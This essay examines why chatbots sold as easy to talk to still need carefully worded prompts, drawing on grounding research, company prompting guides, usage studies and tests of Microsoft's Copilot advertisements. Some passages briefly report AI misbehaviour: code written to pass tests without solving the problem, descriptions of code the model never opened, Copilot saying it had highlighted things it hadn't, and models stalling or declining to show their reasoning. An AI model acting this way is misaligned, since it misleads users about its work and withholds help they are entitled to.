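# Why chatbots sold as easy to talk to still need carefully written prompts

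## Requests that leave things out, and how people and chatbots handle them

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are computer programs that take typed or spoken requests on any subject and reply in ordinary language. Their makers advertise them as something anyone can talk to, and they will reply to almost anything. But users often get a better answer if they spell out what they want, warn the chatbot about mistakes it is likely to make and tell it when to ask questions than if they simply ask. The prompt is everything the user writes or says to the chatbot, including attached files and standing instructions.

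Most requests leave something out. A request is underspecified when it lacks something the chatbot needs to do what the user wants. Hopkins, Boggust and Suresh give some examples in *Chatbot Evaluation Is (Sometimes) Ill-Posed*. "What is a bank?" is ambiguous because it could reasonably be about rivers or money, and each reading has its own answer. A user who supplies x + y = 36 and asks for z has left out part of the problem. No word is unclear in a request for a picture of America's founding fathers, but the user might be revising for a history test or sketching something like the musical *Hamilton*.

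People leave things out of requests even with the full details in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which hired annotators had to pass on a complete written instruction through a chat window. They conveyed all of it 34% of the time.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, largely by rewarding replies that people or other models judge to be good. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants ChatGPT and its other models to behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. Some messages come from the user, and some are the model's own earlier replies. Others come from OpenAI or an app's developer, and the user may never see them. The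 model produces the next message in the list.

The model has no memory of the chat from one message to the next. Each new message goes in with all the earlier messages and replies, according to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation for Claude. The context window is the total amount of text the model can draw on at once, including the reply it is writing. On recent Claude models it holds up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is several long novels. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows. When a ChatGPT conversation gets too long to fit, OpenAI cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice.

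Many chatbots can now also remember things from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, but it does not keep every detail. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, shows how much difference memory can make. A user asks what they need to buy to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes, and recommends a particular trigger.

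In an example from the same announcement, a user back home in California asks for takeaway food and gets a list of places in Singapore because the stored note about a trip is out of date. OpenAI built the new system partly to fix this. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays the company's figures, which show factual recall rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and adherence to the user's preferences rising from 55.3% to 71.3%. The improvement is large, but plenty of misses remain. Hopkins and colleagues raise a problem that better recall won't solve: a detail from yesterday's conversation may be irrelevant or misleading today.

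A fact about the user can get into a reply through the prompt, the earlier turns or the memory, including any files and apps the memory can reach. Training supplies facts about the world and about what people usually want, but not the date a particular tenant phoned their landlord. If the date is in none of these places, the chatbot can't know it. It can still write a fluent reply, because predicting text only requires something plausible in place of the date.

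The companies mostly want chatbots to fill gaps this way. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour, says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several. It also says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise says models should fill in missing details on their own, especially when they work as agents, which are chatbots that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser. Most of these guesses are probably fine and go unnoticed, but they can be wrong when the user's situation is unusual.

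### How people repair an incomplete request

Two people talking to each other leave out just as much, but they usually still understand each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain how, starting from a recorded exchange. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan argue that he had not managed to ask her anything until the "yeah". They call uttering the words a presentation, which became a contribution to the conversation only once she had accepted it by giving him evidence that she understood.

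In a process called grounding, two people in a conversation work toward understanding until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. How much evidence they need depends on the purpose. In one set of British directory enquiry calls, customers repeated the phone number back to the operator over 70% of the time, but it would be strange to repeat gossip back that way. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes someone arranging to meet a friend. If he really hates being stood up in public, he will want stronger evidence that the friend has understood.

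A nod, an "uh huh" or a reply that fits can be evidence that a listener has understood. A chatbot user has to rely almost entirely on the reply, and I think a fitting reply is weaker evidence than it looks.

 A fluent letter seems to fit the request whether or not the guesses inside it are right.

Clark and Brennan also explain why people don't phrase things fully from the start. Speakers try to limit the combined work for themselves and their listeners, and saying something rough and letting the listener help often takes less effort than planning a perfect sentence. Sometimes the speaker couldn't plan one because they don't know what the listener needs to hear. People who send a chatbot a one-line request are following the same habit, which is sensible when they talk to other people.

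People can leave things out in conversation because listeners often say when something is unclear. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found 2,053 cases of a listener signalling a problem, about one every 1.4 minutes. Listeners used mostly the same types of signal in every language: saying "Huh?", asking about one missing piece ("Who?"), or offering a guess to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to pick the most specific type they could, and the repair took on average no longer than the remark it fixed.

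A chatbot can ask a clarifying question, much like "Who?", to get missing information before it answers or acts. It can also make a stated assumption, much like "She had a boy?", by openly guessing what the user means and working from that guess. It may do neither, though, because post-training can favour an immediate answer over a question.

Chat windows also make it harder to repair misunderstandings. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) points out that text chat enforces strict turn-taking, so often the only repair available is one that the other side prompts. A chatbot user sends the whole message and waits for the whole reply, and can't stop mid-sentence at a puzzled look as a speaker can. Clark and Brennan observed that where changing speakers takes more effort, as in letters and email, people try to do more within a single turn. People who write careful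 prompts do the same, because a request that can't be interrupted is in some ways closer to a letter than to a conversation.

### One letter, asked for twice

Suppose a tenant types, "Write a letter to my landlord about the broken boiler." A friend would probably ask whether the landlord already knew. A chatbot may well write a polite letter straight away, perhaps with blanks for the names and dates. Those blanks cover details that every such letter needs, but not the circumstances of this tenant, who has already phoned twice and wants to stay on good terms.

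A careful prompt adds three things to the bare request. Constraints narrow the range of acceptable answers, whether by giving facts, a purpose or a limit on length. Warnings name errors the chatbot is likely to make. Follow-up instructions say how it should behave next. The tenant could keep the original sentence and add these lines:

| Added line | Part of the prompt | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
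| "It stopped on 3 November. I phoned on the 4th and the 12th and nobody came." | Constraint | A letter that reports the fault as new, or makes up dates |
| "I want a repair date within seven days. I'm not asking for money off the rent." | Constraint | A demand the tenant never meant to make |
| "Keep it friendly and under 200 words. I hope to renew the lease in March." | Constraint | A long, legalistic letter that sours the relationship |
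| "I have nothing in writing, so don't mention earlier letters or emails." | Warning | A false claim that the landlord could easily dispute |
| "Don't cite a law or a clause of the lease unless I've pasted it in." | Warning | An outdated or invented citation |
| "Before you write, ask me about anything you would otherwise have to guess." | Follow-up instruction | A silent guess about something the tenant didn't think to mention |
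| "Under the letter, list anything you still assumed." | Follow-up instruction | A wrong guess that the tenant overlooks |

The tenant can only write down the constraints and warnings they realise are relevant. This prompt leaves out which country the flat is in and whether a baby lives there, and either could change the letter. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) describes the same difficulty in programming. A user asks for code that picks out the unique items in a list but doesn't mention that the items must stay in order. The user knows this but doesn't realise it needs saying, so general advice to "state your requirements" doesn't help. Instructing the chatbot to ask questions might help, provided it can recognise what is missing.

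*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), which deals mainly with the long prompts that developers write for their apps, argues that omissions matter less for ordinary users, who need only one satisfactory reply at some point in the chat. That seems right for much of the letter. If the draft wrongly says "as I wrote last week", the tenant will notice and correct it in ten seconds. But the tenant can only correct mistakes they recognise, and an invented statute looks just like a real one.

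### Omission, misuse and lack of ability

The letter can come out wrong for three reasons. The tenant may have left something out. The chatbot may have misused what the tenant told it, for example by threatening to withhold rent after the tenant ruled out asking for money. Or the chatbot may have been unable to write a good letter, however good the prompt.

A rough test is to supply the missing fact and try again. If the new letter is correct, the problem was an omission. If the fact was already in the conversation and the letter contradicts it, the problem was misuse. If the prompt was complete and the letter uses every stated fact correctly but still contains an error, the problem is probably the chatbot's ability. One try isn't conclusive, because the same prompt can produce different replies.

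Richter and colleagues provide evidence that omissions are a separate problem. They gave language models underspecified tasks in mathematics, medicine and coding, and performance fell by as much as 95.3% compared with fully specified versions. Software that rewrites prompts to improve them recovered hardly any of the loss, which makes sense, since better wording can't supply missing facts. Prompts written using task-specific guidelines on what to include did much better, with average gains of 15.5% to 81.7%.

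Real people with the same guidelines might gain less. The prompts came from a simulated user, a language model playing the user's part. Because it had no knowledge of its own to contribute, the researchers showed it the reference answer. They rejected prompts that copied too much of that answer, but they acknowledge that their measure can miss a paraphrase.

The clearest evidence of misuse comes from an experiment in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), by Zeng, Li and colleagues, including Brennan of the grounding theory. One partner described 12 pictures of baskets in order while the other picked them out of a set of 16, over four rounds with the same baskets. Pairs of humans began at about 80% accuracy and passed 90% by the last round, using fewer words each time as they settled on short names such as "scary rodent". When GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest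 model, described the baskets to a human, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 points a round. Although the model had the full dialogue history each time, it kept adding needless new descriptions and sometimes went through the baskets in the wrong order.

The researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick, which may explain part of the decline. With reasoning off, two copies of GPT-5.2 working together fell from 92% to 77%. With it on, they finished at 92% or 100%, though Zeng and colleagues ran each of these versions at most twice and the pairs remained wordy. The result is better evidence that a model can fail to use information it has than of how often current chatbots do so.

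Lack of ability is easier to recognise in principle. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* tells users that Claude may lack up-to-date information on some subjects and can produce convincing quotations with no basis in fact. This is why the tenant included a warning about citing laws. The warning may keep a bad citation out of the letter, but it doesn't add to the chatbot's knowledge of housing law. The tenant still needs a lawyer or a chatbot that can look up the law.

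OpenAI draws a similar line between misunderstanding a task and making mistakes in carrying it out. If a request to "clean up my desktop" ends with every file deleted, that is a misunderstanding, and a clarifying question could have prevented it. If a model understands a question about medication but gives the wrong dose, that is an error of execution. Misuse and inability are harder to separate, because keeping track of a long conversation is itself an ability. If the product has cut the start of a long chat, the model no longer has access to what the user said there. Repeating the missing fact will fix that, but it may not help if the model had the fact and didn't use it.

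## ChatGPT and Claude: the launch promises and the prompting guides

OpenAI and Anthropic present their chatbots as easy to talk to, but they also publish long guides on how to word a request. On the day it released ChatGPT, OpenAI put both the promise and a warning about wording on the same page.

### The launch page of November 2022

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT on a short web page and presented conversation as the product's main strength. The company wrote that "the dialogue format" let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises.

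The announcement also listed ChatGPT's limitations, two of which were about prompts. ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in phrasing, so it might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly after a slight rewording. Ideally it would also ask a clarifying question when a query was ambiguous, but "our current models usually guess what the user intended". So OpenAI knew from the start that users would have to supply details the chatbot didn't ask for.

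Oddly, ChatGPT asks clarifying questions in the first sample conversation on the page. A programmer pastes in some code and says it isn't working as expected. ChatGPT asks what the code is supposed to do and whether this is all of it. The programmer replies that it's only part, that an error never surfaces, and that the "channel" (a pipe for passing messages between parts of a program) may be to blame. ChatGPT then suggests that the code never closes the channel and recommends adding a line to close it, but the second statement in the pasted code already does that. ChatGPT asked a good question and still ignored something the user had supplied, so a more careful prompt might not have helped much.

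### The promise today

The current pages also mix promises of ease with calls for users to adapt. In *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, Anthropic invites people to start "with as little as an idea" and get to finished work. It later says that getting the most from the model "requires a change in how you work with it".

OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026) tells readers to think of prompting as "a conversation with a colleague". It then gives three versions of one request, labelled okay, better and best. The okay version is "Explain machine learning." The best version asks for an analogy about learning a skill such as cooking, in under 100 words and without technical terms, and specifies what each of three short paragraphs should contain. Few people give a colleague that much detail when they ask for something. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page about its coding agent Codex, says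 that Codex, like ChatGPT, "is only as effective as the instructions you give it".

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* makes a more accurate comparison, likening Claude to "a brilliant but new employee" who doesn't yet know how the user's workplace does things. A new employee is easy to talk to but still needs a briefing. All of these are help pages at least as much as sales pages, so they probably contain more caveats than an advertisement like Microsoft's for Copilot.

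### What the guides tell users to write

Eric Provencher, in *OpenAI 官方 Prompt 指南*, a Chinese-English edition of OpenAI's guide for ordinary ChatGPT users, lists four things worth stating:

- the goal
- the context, including any files or sources
- the output, meaning its format, length and level of detail
- the boundaries, meaning what must stay unchanged and what ChatGPT should avoid or check first

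None of the four is required. OpenAI's example of context in *Prompting fundamentals* is a family trip to Prague with a two-year-old who loves trains. The parents want to use public transport as much as possible. No model, however capable, could work out those details from a request for an itinerary.

Anthropic wrote its guide mainly for developers who build apps on Claude, but much of it applies to anyone. It advises users to give reasons as well as rules. "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce ellipses, because Claude can generalize from the explanation. The guide also warns that Claude may take a polite request literally. If a programmer asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them when the programmer wanted them made. Writing "Change this function" instead fixes this.

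Both companies also tell users which errors to guard against. OpenAI's sample boundaries include "Flag missing information instead of guessing", leaving approved dates and budget figures unchanged, and drafting a message without sending it. Provencher advises choosing the one or two that matter most. For important work, users should ask for a final check, such as whether every action item has an owner and a due date, and then review the result themselves.

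Anthropic's list is longer, partly because developers often leave their apps to run unattended. Claude may describe code it hasn't opened, add features nobody requested, or write code that passes the tests without solving the general problem. For questions about long documents, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to quote the relevant passages first. For apps that might answer questions about children's medicines, the company supplies instructions for developers to copy word for word. Claude is to ask for the child's age and weight if the user has given neither, and to take the dose from the product's label, not from memory. Anthropic presumably supplies these instructions because it doesn't trust its current models to do this every time without them.

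The two companies differ most in their follow-up instructions. Anthropic mostly wants users to invite questions and objections, with lines such as "Push back if my assumptions are wrong" and "Tell me what you're uncertain about". Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* has teams spend ten minutes writing a "collaboration preamble", a short statement of how the chatbot should treat them, for the start of important conversations. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the engineer Thariq Shihipar recommends "Interview me one question at a time about anything ambiguous", with priority for questions whose answers would change the design.

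Shihipar also asks for what he calls a blind spot pass. He had to edit a video and didn't know what colour grading was, so he couldn't say what he wanted from it. He first tried choosing between variations, then asked Claude to teach him about colour grading. The same request might have helped the tenant with the landlord letter, if the chatbot had enough information about housing.

OpenAI's latest advice to developers often aims to make its models ask fewer questions. *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, and that it can stop when the user expected it to carry on. OpenAI supplies prompts to curb this, including one that tells the model to treat "can you..." as an instruction to act. A sample prompt in *Using GPT-6.2* lets the model stop for clarification only if the scope of the task changes significantly,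 the model can't proceed, the user has a decision to make, or the next step is irreversible or destructive. Otherwise it should make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them.

OpenAI listed guessing as a limitation in 2022, but in 2026 it is telling developers how to make the model guess more, provided the model states its guesses. That is progress on the original complaint. But the advice covers long tasks the model carries out for a developer's app, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT asks often enough about an ordinary one-line request.

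### Which older advice has survived

Around 2023, popular prompting advice relied heavily on tricks, such as telling the model to think step by step, writing the opening words of its answer, or putting important rules in capitals. The current guides have dropped much of this advice.

| Older advice | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | Mostly gone, because current models reason before they reply. It remains a fallback when that reasoning is switched off |
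| Write the first words of the reply | Gone. Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject it |
| "CRITICAL: You MUST..." | Gone. Some newer models overreact to it, so plain wording works better |
| Script every step | Mostly gone. Describe the result, and the process only if it matters |
| Give examples | Disputed |
| Give the chatbot a role | Kept |
| Try the prompt on a colleague | Kept |
| State the purpose, reader, format and limits | Kept |

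OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older prompts spelled out the process because earlier models needed help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, the same detail can add noise and lead to "overly mechanical answers".

The colleague test goes back at least to May 2024, when Anthropic's *Be clear & direct* called it the golden rule. It advised showing the prompt to a friend or colleague, and said that if they're confused, Claude probably will be too. The guide uses nearly the same words today. Advice about roles has been less consistent. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that role definitions, "once dismissed as outdated", are back at the top of OpenAI's recommended prompt structure.

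The advice on using examples conflicts. According to notes by the programmer Simon Willison, adding examples to a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes, is no longer best practice for models like Claude Fable 5. Lists of "don't do X" can also make results worse, according to the notes, and the system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recently shrank by 80%. Yet Anthropic still calls examples "one of the most reliable ways" to steer Claude's format and tone in its own guide.

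Even recent advice can quickly become outdated. In February 2026 Anthropic suggested that users write "Walk me through your reasoning before giving me the answer." By November it was warning in its developer guide that several current models might decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. The warning may not apply to an ordinary user's casual request, but the user has no easy way to find out.

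Most of the abandoned advice was about getting a weaker model to perform well, while most of what remains is about giving the model information it has no other way to get. Roles and examples don't fit neatly into either category, which might be why advice about them keeps changing.

### How often users follow the advice

Anthropic (2026) tried to measure this in its *AI Fluency Index*, published that February. The researchers took 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from the week of 20 to 26 January 2026. A filter removed greetings, test messages and small talk, and kept only conversations with several exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each conversation showed each of 11 behaviours. These came from a framework that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller had developed with Anthropic.

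Users refined their request or built on earlier replies in 85.7% of the conversations. They made their goal clear in 51.1%, gave an example of a good result in 41.1%, and specified a format in 30%. They told Claude how to interact with them in only 30%, said who the output was for in 17.6%, and checked important facts in 8.7%.

The 85.7% figure is hard to interpret. The filter kept only conversations with several exchanges, so it excluded people who asked one question and left, whether or not they liked the answer. People may also have refined their requests because their first prompt was poor. Anthropic found that conversations with refinement showed an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in those without, and it acknowledges that harder tasks might explain both the refinement and the other behaviours.

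More worryingly, in the 12.3% of conversations that produced something like a document, an app or code, users gave fuller instructions but examined the result less. They made their goal clear in 64% of these conversations, compared with 49.3% of the others. But they pointed out missing context in 15.8%, against 21%, and checked facts in 5.5%, against 9.2%. Some may have tested the code or shown the draft to a colleague, which Anthropic couldn't see. Still, the finding fits the worry about the landlord letter, that users miss the guesses in a reply that looks finished.

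Anthropic acknowledges that the users were probably early adopters, that the data covers one week and one product, and that a yes-or-no label misses partial cases. The results held steady from day to day and across six languages. But Anthropic was studying its own customers with its own model as the judge, and it doesn't report how often the model agreed with human readers. Most importantly, the index doesn't measure whether the answers were any good. The 30% figure shows that most users skip the follow-up instruction, but not that they lose anything by skipping it, and a user who only wants a synonym for "happy" doesn't.

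Axios' *Finish Line* ended its write-up of the index with "It's not always them; it's you." The same article quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who puts much of the blame on the choice of model. He writes that people who post examples of "AI doing something stupid" are usually using free models or haven't selected a smarter one. The index doesn't break its results down by model, so it can't show how much the choice of model affects them.

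Mollick's own experiments give another reason for doubt. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that politeness toward a model improved its performance in some cases and worsened it in others. Constraining the answer also had mixed effects, and it was hard to predict whether either approach would help with a given question. These findings aren't about the index itself, but they make it risky to treat a count of good habits as a measure of skill. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, adds that refining for too long can backfire as irrelevant text piles up in the chat, so a skilled user sometimes starts again.

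### Whether better models make careful prompts unnecessary

The makers can argue that careful prompting matters less every year. Provencher tells users that "a short prompt is often enough" and that the first one doesn't need to be perfect. When GPT-5 was new, OpenAI advised that users could clarify mid-conversation, without starting over, if the answer wasn't quite right. The newest models also need fewer prompting tricks.

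Good evidence supports parts of this. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the admission test for American law schools with no added prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. The strongest models scored 97–99% every time. On a larger set of 1,037 practice questions, none of the eight models showed a statistically significant difference between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which are now more than a year old, scores differed by at most two percentage points.

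Experiments also show the decline of prompting tricks. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, compared older and newer models from three families. Structured prompting helped GPT-4o less than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes hurt its performance, while the Qwen models continued to benefit from examples. The change in the GPT models was therefore under way well before the current generation. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) lists several similar results, including one in which asking for step-by-step reasoning helped ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to models built to reason.

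But the LSAT result only shows that phrasing hardly matters when a question includes everything needed to answer it, as law school test questions do. Richter and colleagues used underspecified tasks to test what happens when information is missing. The gap between complete and incomplete prompts was at least 10.9 percentage points, and the models struggled to identify what was missing.

A better model may guess the missing detail correctly more often. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, researchers wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some out of the prompt and checked whether the output still met them. Models could often guess the unstated requirements, but not consistently, and were more likely to get worse at these than at stated ones after a model update. A prompt that relies on the model guessing correctly could therefore stop working when the company upgrades the chatbot.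 Putting all the requirements in a single prompt also hurt performance, which fits OpenAI's advice to focus on the few boundaries that matter most.

Phrasing still matters on tasks without one clear right answer, too. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models identical data on gene activity and asked them to rank the top 20 genes from a set of borderline cases, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Depending on the model, the two lists ranged from almost identical to almost completely different. The lists could differ widely even when each prompt gave very stable results on repeated runs, so a scientist would not have found the problem by rerunning the same prompt.

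Some old prompting tricks still work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared prompts that ended by calling the model "world-class" at the task with prompts that called it "skilled". The "world-class" output won 61.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. It won 74.4% for essays and 54.4% for translation, though the translation result could easily be chance.

Whether such effects are improvements depends on what the user wants. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), a general expert role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the score for readability and directness from 4.90 to 4.72, while overall quality stayed at about 4.05. A specialist might prefer the deeper answer and a beginner the clearer one, so users would be more direct if they said which they are instead of assigning the chatbot a role.

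Users can correct a poor first answer, as the makers also argue, but only if they notice the errors. Later experiments also suggest that splitting a request over several turns has drawbacks. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared three ways of asking across four types of task and three chatbots: a raw request, one improved with a checklist, and one that had the chatbot ask clarifying questions first. The checklist version scored highest and needed one turn on average. Clarifying questions beat the raw request, but less consistently, and they usually took extra turns. If users already know the relevant details, writing them down seems quicker than waiting for the chatbot to ask.

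People with plenty of practice still leave those details out. *Prompt Coach* (2026) scored prompts by professional software developers on eight qualities. At the start, they averaged 79.87 for clarity but only 50.51 for including constraints and 56.56 for context. The developers wrote clearly but tended not to mention the limits and circumstances that the code had to respect. After an hour with an automated tutor, their overall average rose from 63.04 to 71.69. This improvement is less informative than the starting scores because the grader used the same model and set-up as the tutor's own evaluator, so the developers may partly have learned what scores well with that grader.

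Shihipar's experience at Anthropic suggests that better models may make this weakness more important. He writes that Claude Fable is the first model where his own ability to clarify the unknowns limits the quality of the work. A fuller briefing was less useful when the model's ability was the limit. He also expects more unknowns as the job gets bigger, so a user who hands over a whole project in one sentence leaves the model far more to guess than one who asks for a letter.

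## Microsoft's Copilot advertisements and the checks made on them

Microsoft has gone further than OpenAI and Anthropic, at least in its advertising, in telling customers they needn't be good at prompting. It sells several products under the name Copilot, including one for businesses that works inside Word, Excel and other office programs, and one for anyone with a Windows 11 computer. In 2025 an advertising watchdog examined Microsoft's claims for the business product, and a journalist tried the prompts from its television advertisements for the Windows product.

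### The National Advertising Division's decision

The National Advertising Division (NAD) reported its findings in *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the decision that closed case 7390 on 30 May 2025. The American advertising industry set up NAD in 1971 to regulate itself, so NAD can recommend changes but can't impose fines. It often acts on outside complaints, but it opened this case as part of its routine monitoring.

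Under NAD's rules, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for every message its advertising reasonably conveys, including messages it didn't intend. A statement can be literally true and still mislead. NAD therefore examined what Microsoft's website implied as well as what it stated. The implied claims included these:

- Copilot works with all of a user's files, with no important limits on their type, size, length or number.
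- Copilot works equally well in every Office app.
- Business Chat, a text chatbot that draws on company data and the web, can do everything Copilot does in those apps.
- A prompt works equally well in every Office app and in Business Chat.
- People can use Copilot with little time spent learning.
- Copilot speeds up work and saves companies money.

NAD accepted that Copilot could summarize documents and draft new text, as Microsoft had shown in demonstrations. It also allowed the claims about files, although the pages where they appeared didn't mention limits of 80,000 words for a summary and 3,000 for a rewrite. Microsoft's records from a typical working week showed very few failed or cut-off responses, and few customers had complained. NAD concluded that the limits didn't affect how people used Copilot.

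That seems fair for size limits, since Microsoft can count the files that exceed them. But it couldn't tell from the same records that a summary was poor because the user never said what it was for. Microsoft told NAD that Copilot can choose its own source material but may produce a better result if the user links to a specific file.

NAD objected to the word "seamlessly". Microsoft had advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data" and Business Chat as helping people "in the flow of work". NAD took this to mean that work would continue from one app to the next without interruption and with fewer manual steps. But Business Chat could only produce text, however carefully the user wrote the prompt. Copilot in PowerPoint could create slides, while someone using Business Chat had to copy the text and paste it into PowerPoint. Microsoft called both of them Copilot, so NAD thought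 customers wouldn't necessarily know the difference, and it recommended that Microsoft disclose the limits clearly.

Microsoft argued that its buyers were mainly IT and business managers, who could ask questions during a sales process of about nine months. NAD answered that the claims were on a public website and that later explanations can't correct a misleading advertisement. By the same reasoning, a prompting guide that customers find after buying wouldn't excuse an advertisement claiming they didn't need one.

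NAD made no separate finding on whether one prompt works equally well everywhere or whether Copilot takes little time to learn. Its finding on Business Chat counts against the claim about prompts, because a request for slides would have worked in PowerPoint and failed in the chat. The evidence on learning is weaker and comes from Microsoft's survey of 885 business users, in which 67% of those with three to six weeks' experience said they were more productive, compared with 75% of those with more than ten weeks'. The difference may mean that people need weeks to learn the product, or that those who disliked it had stopped using it and so weren't in the later group.

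NAD objected that the survey measured how productive people felt. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the percentages or explain what they were based on. It didn't assess five other figures, including "Writing a first draft 43% faster", because Microsoft had already permanently withdrawn them. Microsoft disagreed with NAD about what the advertisements' wording implied but agreed to follow the recommendations.

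The decision does not settle whether a company must warn customers that its chatbot needs careful prompts. In a note on NAD's 2025 annual report, the law firm Katten advises advertisers to disclose when AI features "require specific inputs" or work only in certain conditions. That advice could cover prompting, but Katten's example is a baby monitor that detected crying with about 78% accuracy, and only at certain distances with the baby in frame.

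### "The computer you can talk to"

Less than five months after the decision, Microsoft made a bolder promise about its Windows product, with the slogan "Meet the computer you can talk to". The company wrote in *Making every Windows 11 PC an AI PC* (2025) that the power of AI had "often been gated behind your skill at prompting". It explained that more context and detail get a richer response but are tedious to type. With voice, it said, getting something done would be "as easy as just asking for it". A feature called Copilot Vision would also look at whatever the user chose to share on screen.

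Microsoft had described the problem well, and voice input and screen sharing could fix part of it. Most people speak faster than they type, and sharing a screen can save them from describing what is on it. But users still have to work out which missing details matter. Microsoft also reported that people engage with Copilot twice as much by voice as by text, but this doesn't show that they got what they wanted, because having to repeat a request also increases engagement.

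Microsoft was more candid on a page inviting people to make holiday pictures with Copilot, where it said that writing an image prompt "can be daunting" and gave a formula for writing one.

### The Verge's tests

Antonio Di Benedetto spent a week trying the advertised prompts on Copilot for the technology site The Verge, and reported the results in November in *Talking to Windows' Copilot AI makes a computer feel incompetent* (2025). A month later he did the same with a Christmas advertisement and reported on it in *Microsoft's holiday Copilot ad is wrapped in empty promises* (2025). He shared his screen with Copilot and asked what the actors had asked. When an advertisement didn't show the material it used, he found his own, such as the manual for an Ikea shelf.

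| Prompt in the advertisement | What Copilot did for Di Benedetto | Would a clearer prompt have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| "What mic is she using in this video?" | Named an older version of the microphone, and twice a different make | Probably not |
| "What sort of thrust does this thing have on it?" | Failed to recognize a Saturn V rocket, though the slide named it | Yes, once he named the rocket |
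| "How do I go there?" (about a picture of a cave) | Never identified the cave in about 20 tries | Only in part |
| "Help me turn my portfolio into a bio" | Wrote clichés about a "visual storyteller" | Probably |
| "Show me how to sync my holiday lights to my music" | Gave some correct steps, then described buttons that didn't exist | Probably not |
| "Help me figure out these instructions" | Mistook dowels for screws or nails, and page numbers for step numbers | Probably not |
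| "Convert this recipe on my screen so it feeds 12" (another actor shouts "14!") | Worked out a few of the amounts and left him the rest | Perhaps |
| A request to check a homeowners' association's rules | Found the rule on large inflatables but wouldn't say whether a reindeer broke it | Perhaps |

The last column is a judgement, because Di Benedetto didn't compare the advertised prompts with carefully written versions of the same requests. He was one person using one product, and for most prompts he didn't report how many times he tried. His tests are good evidence that the advertised prompts didn't work reliably, but much weaker evidence about how much careful prompts would have helped.

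### What better wording could have fixed

In most of the failures, Copilot misread a picture or a screen, and the user hadn't left out any information it needed. With the lights, it told Di Benedetto to press a green "Apply" button that was really a colour setting, and it kept saying it had highlighted things when it hadn't. An instruction such as "only mention buttons you can see" might have made it invent things less often, but it wouldn't have made Copilot better at reading the screen.

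Copilot lacked some of the features he wanted. It couldn't switch Windows to dark mode, and when he asked it to "run some simulations on burn time" for the rocket, as in the advertisement, it replied that it couldn't and referred him to another program. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Verge that Copilot Actions, a separate feature for acting on files on the computer, wasn't available yet.

The rocket is the clearest case of a better prompt helping. Once Di Benedetto said it was a Saturn V, Copilot put the thrust at 7.5 million pounds, which is about right. But the name was already on the slide he was sharing, and he had to repeat it only because Copilot had read the slide poorly.

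The question "How do I go there?" is ambiguous. About a third of the time, Copilot explained how to find the picture in the computer's folders, which a user could have prevented by saying they wanted to visit the cave. But that wording still wouldn't have given Copilot the cave's location. Copilot appeared to rely on the file name. When Di Benedetto renamed the picture "new-jersey-crystal-caves-limestone.jpg", it told him about a cave in New Jersey, although the real one is in Mexico. The picture was hard to place, and Di Benedetto's editor found a match only by searching through travellers' photos.

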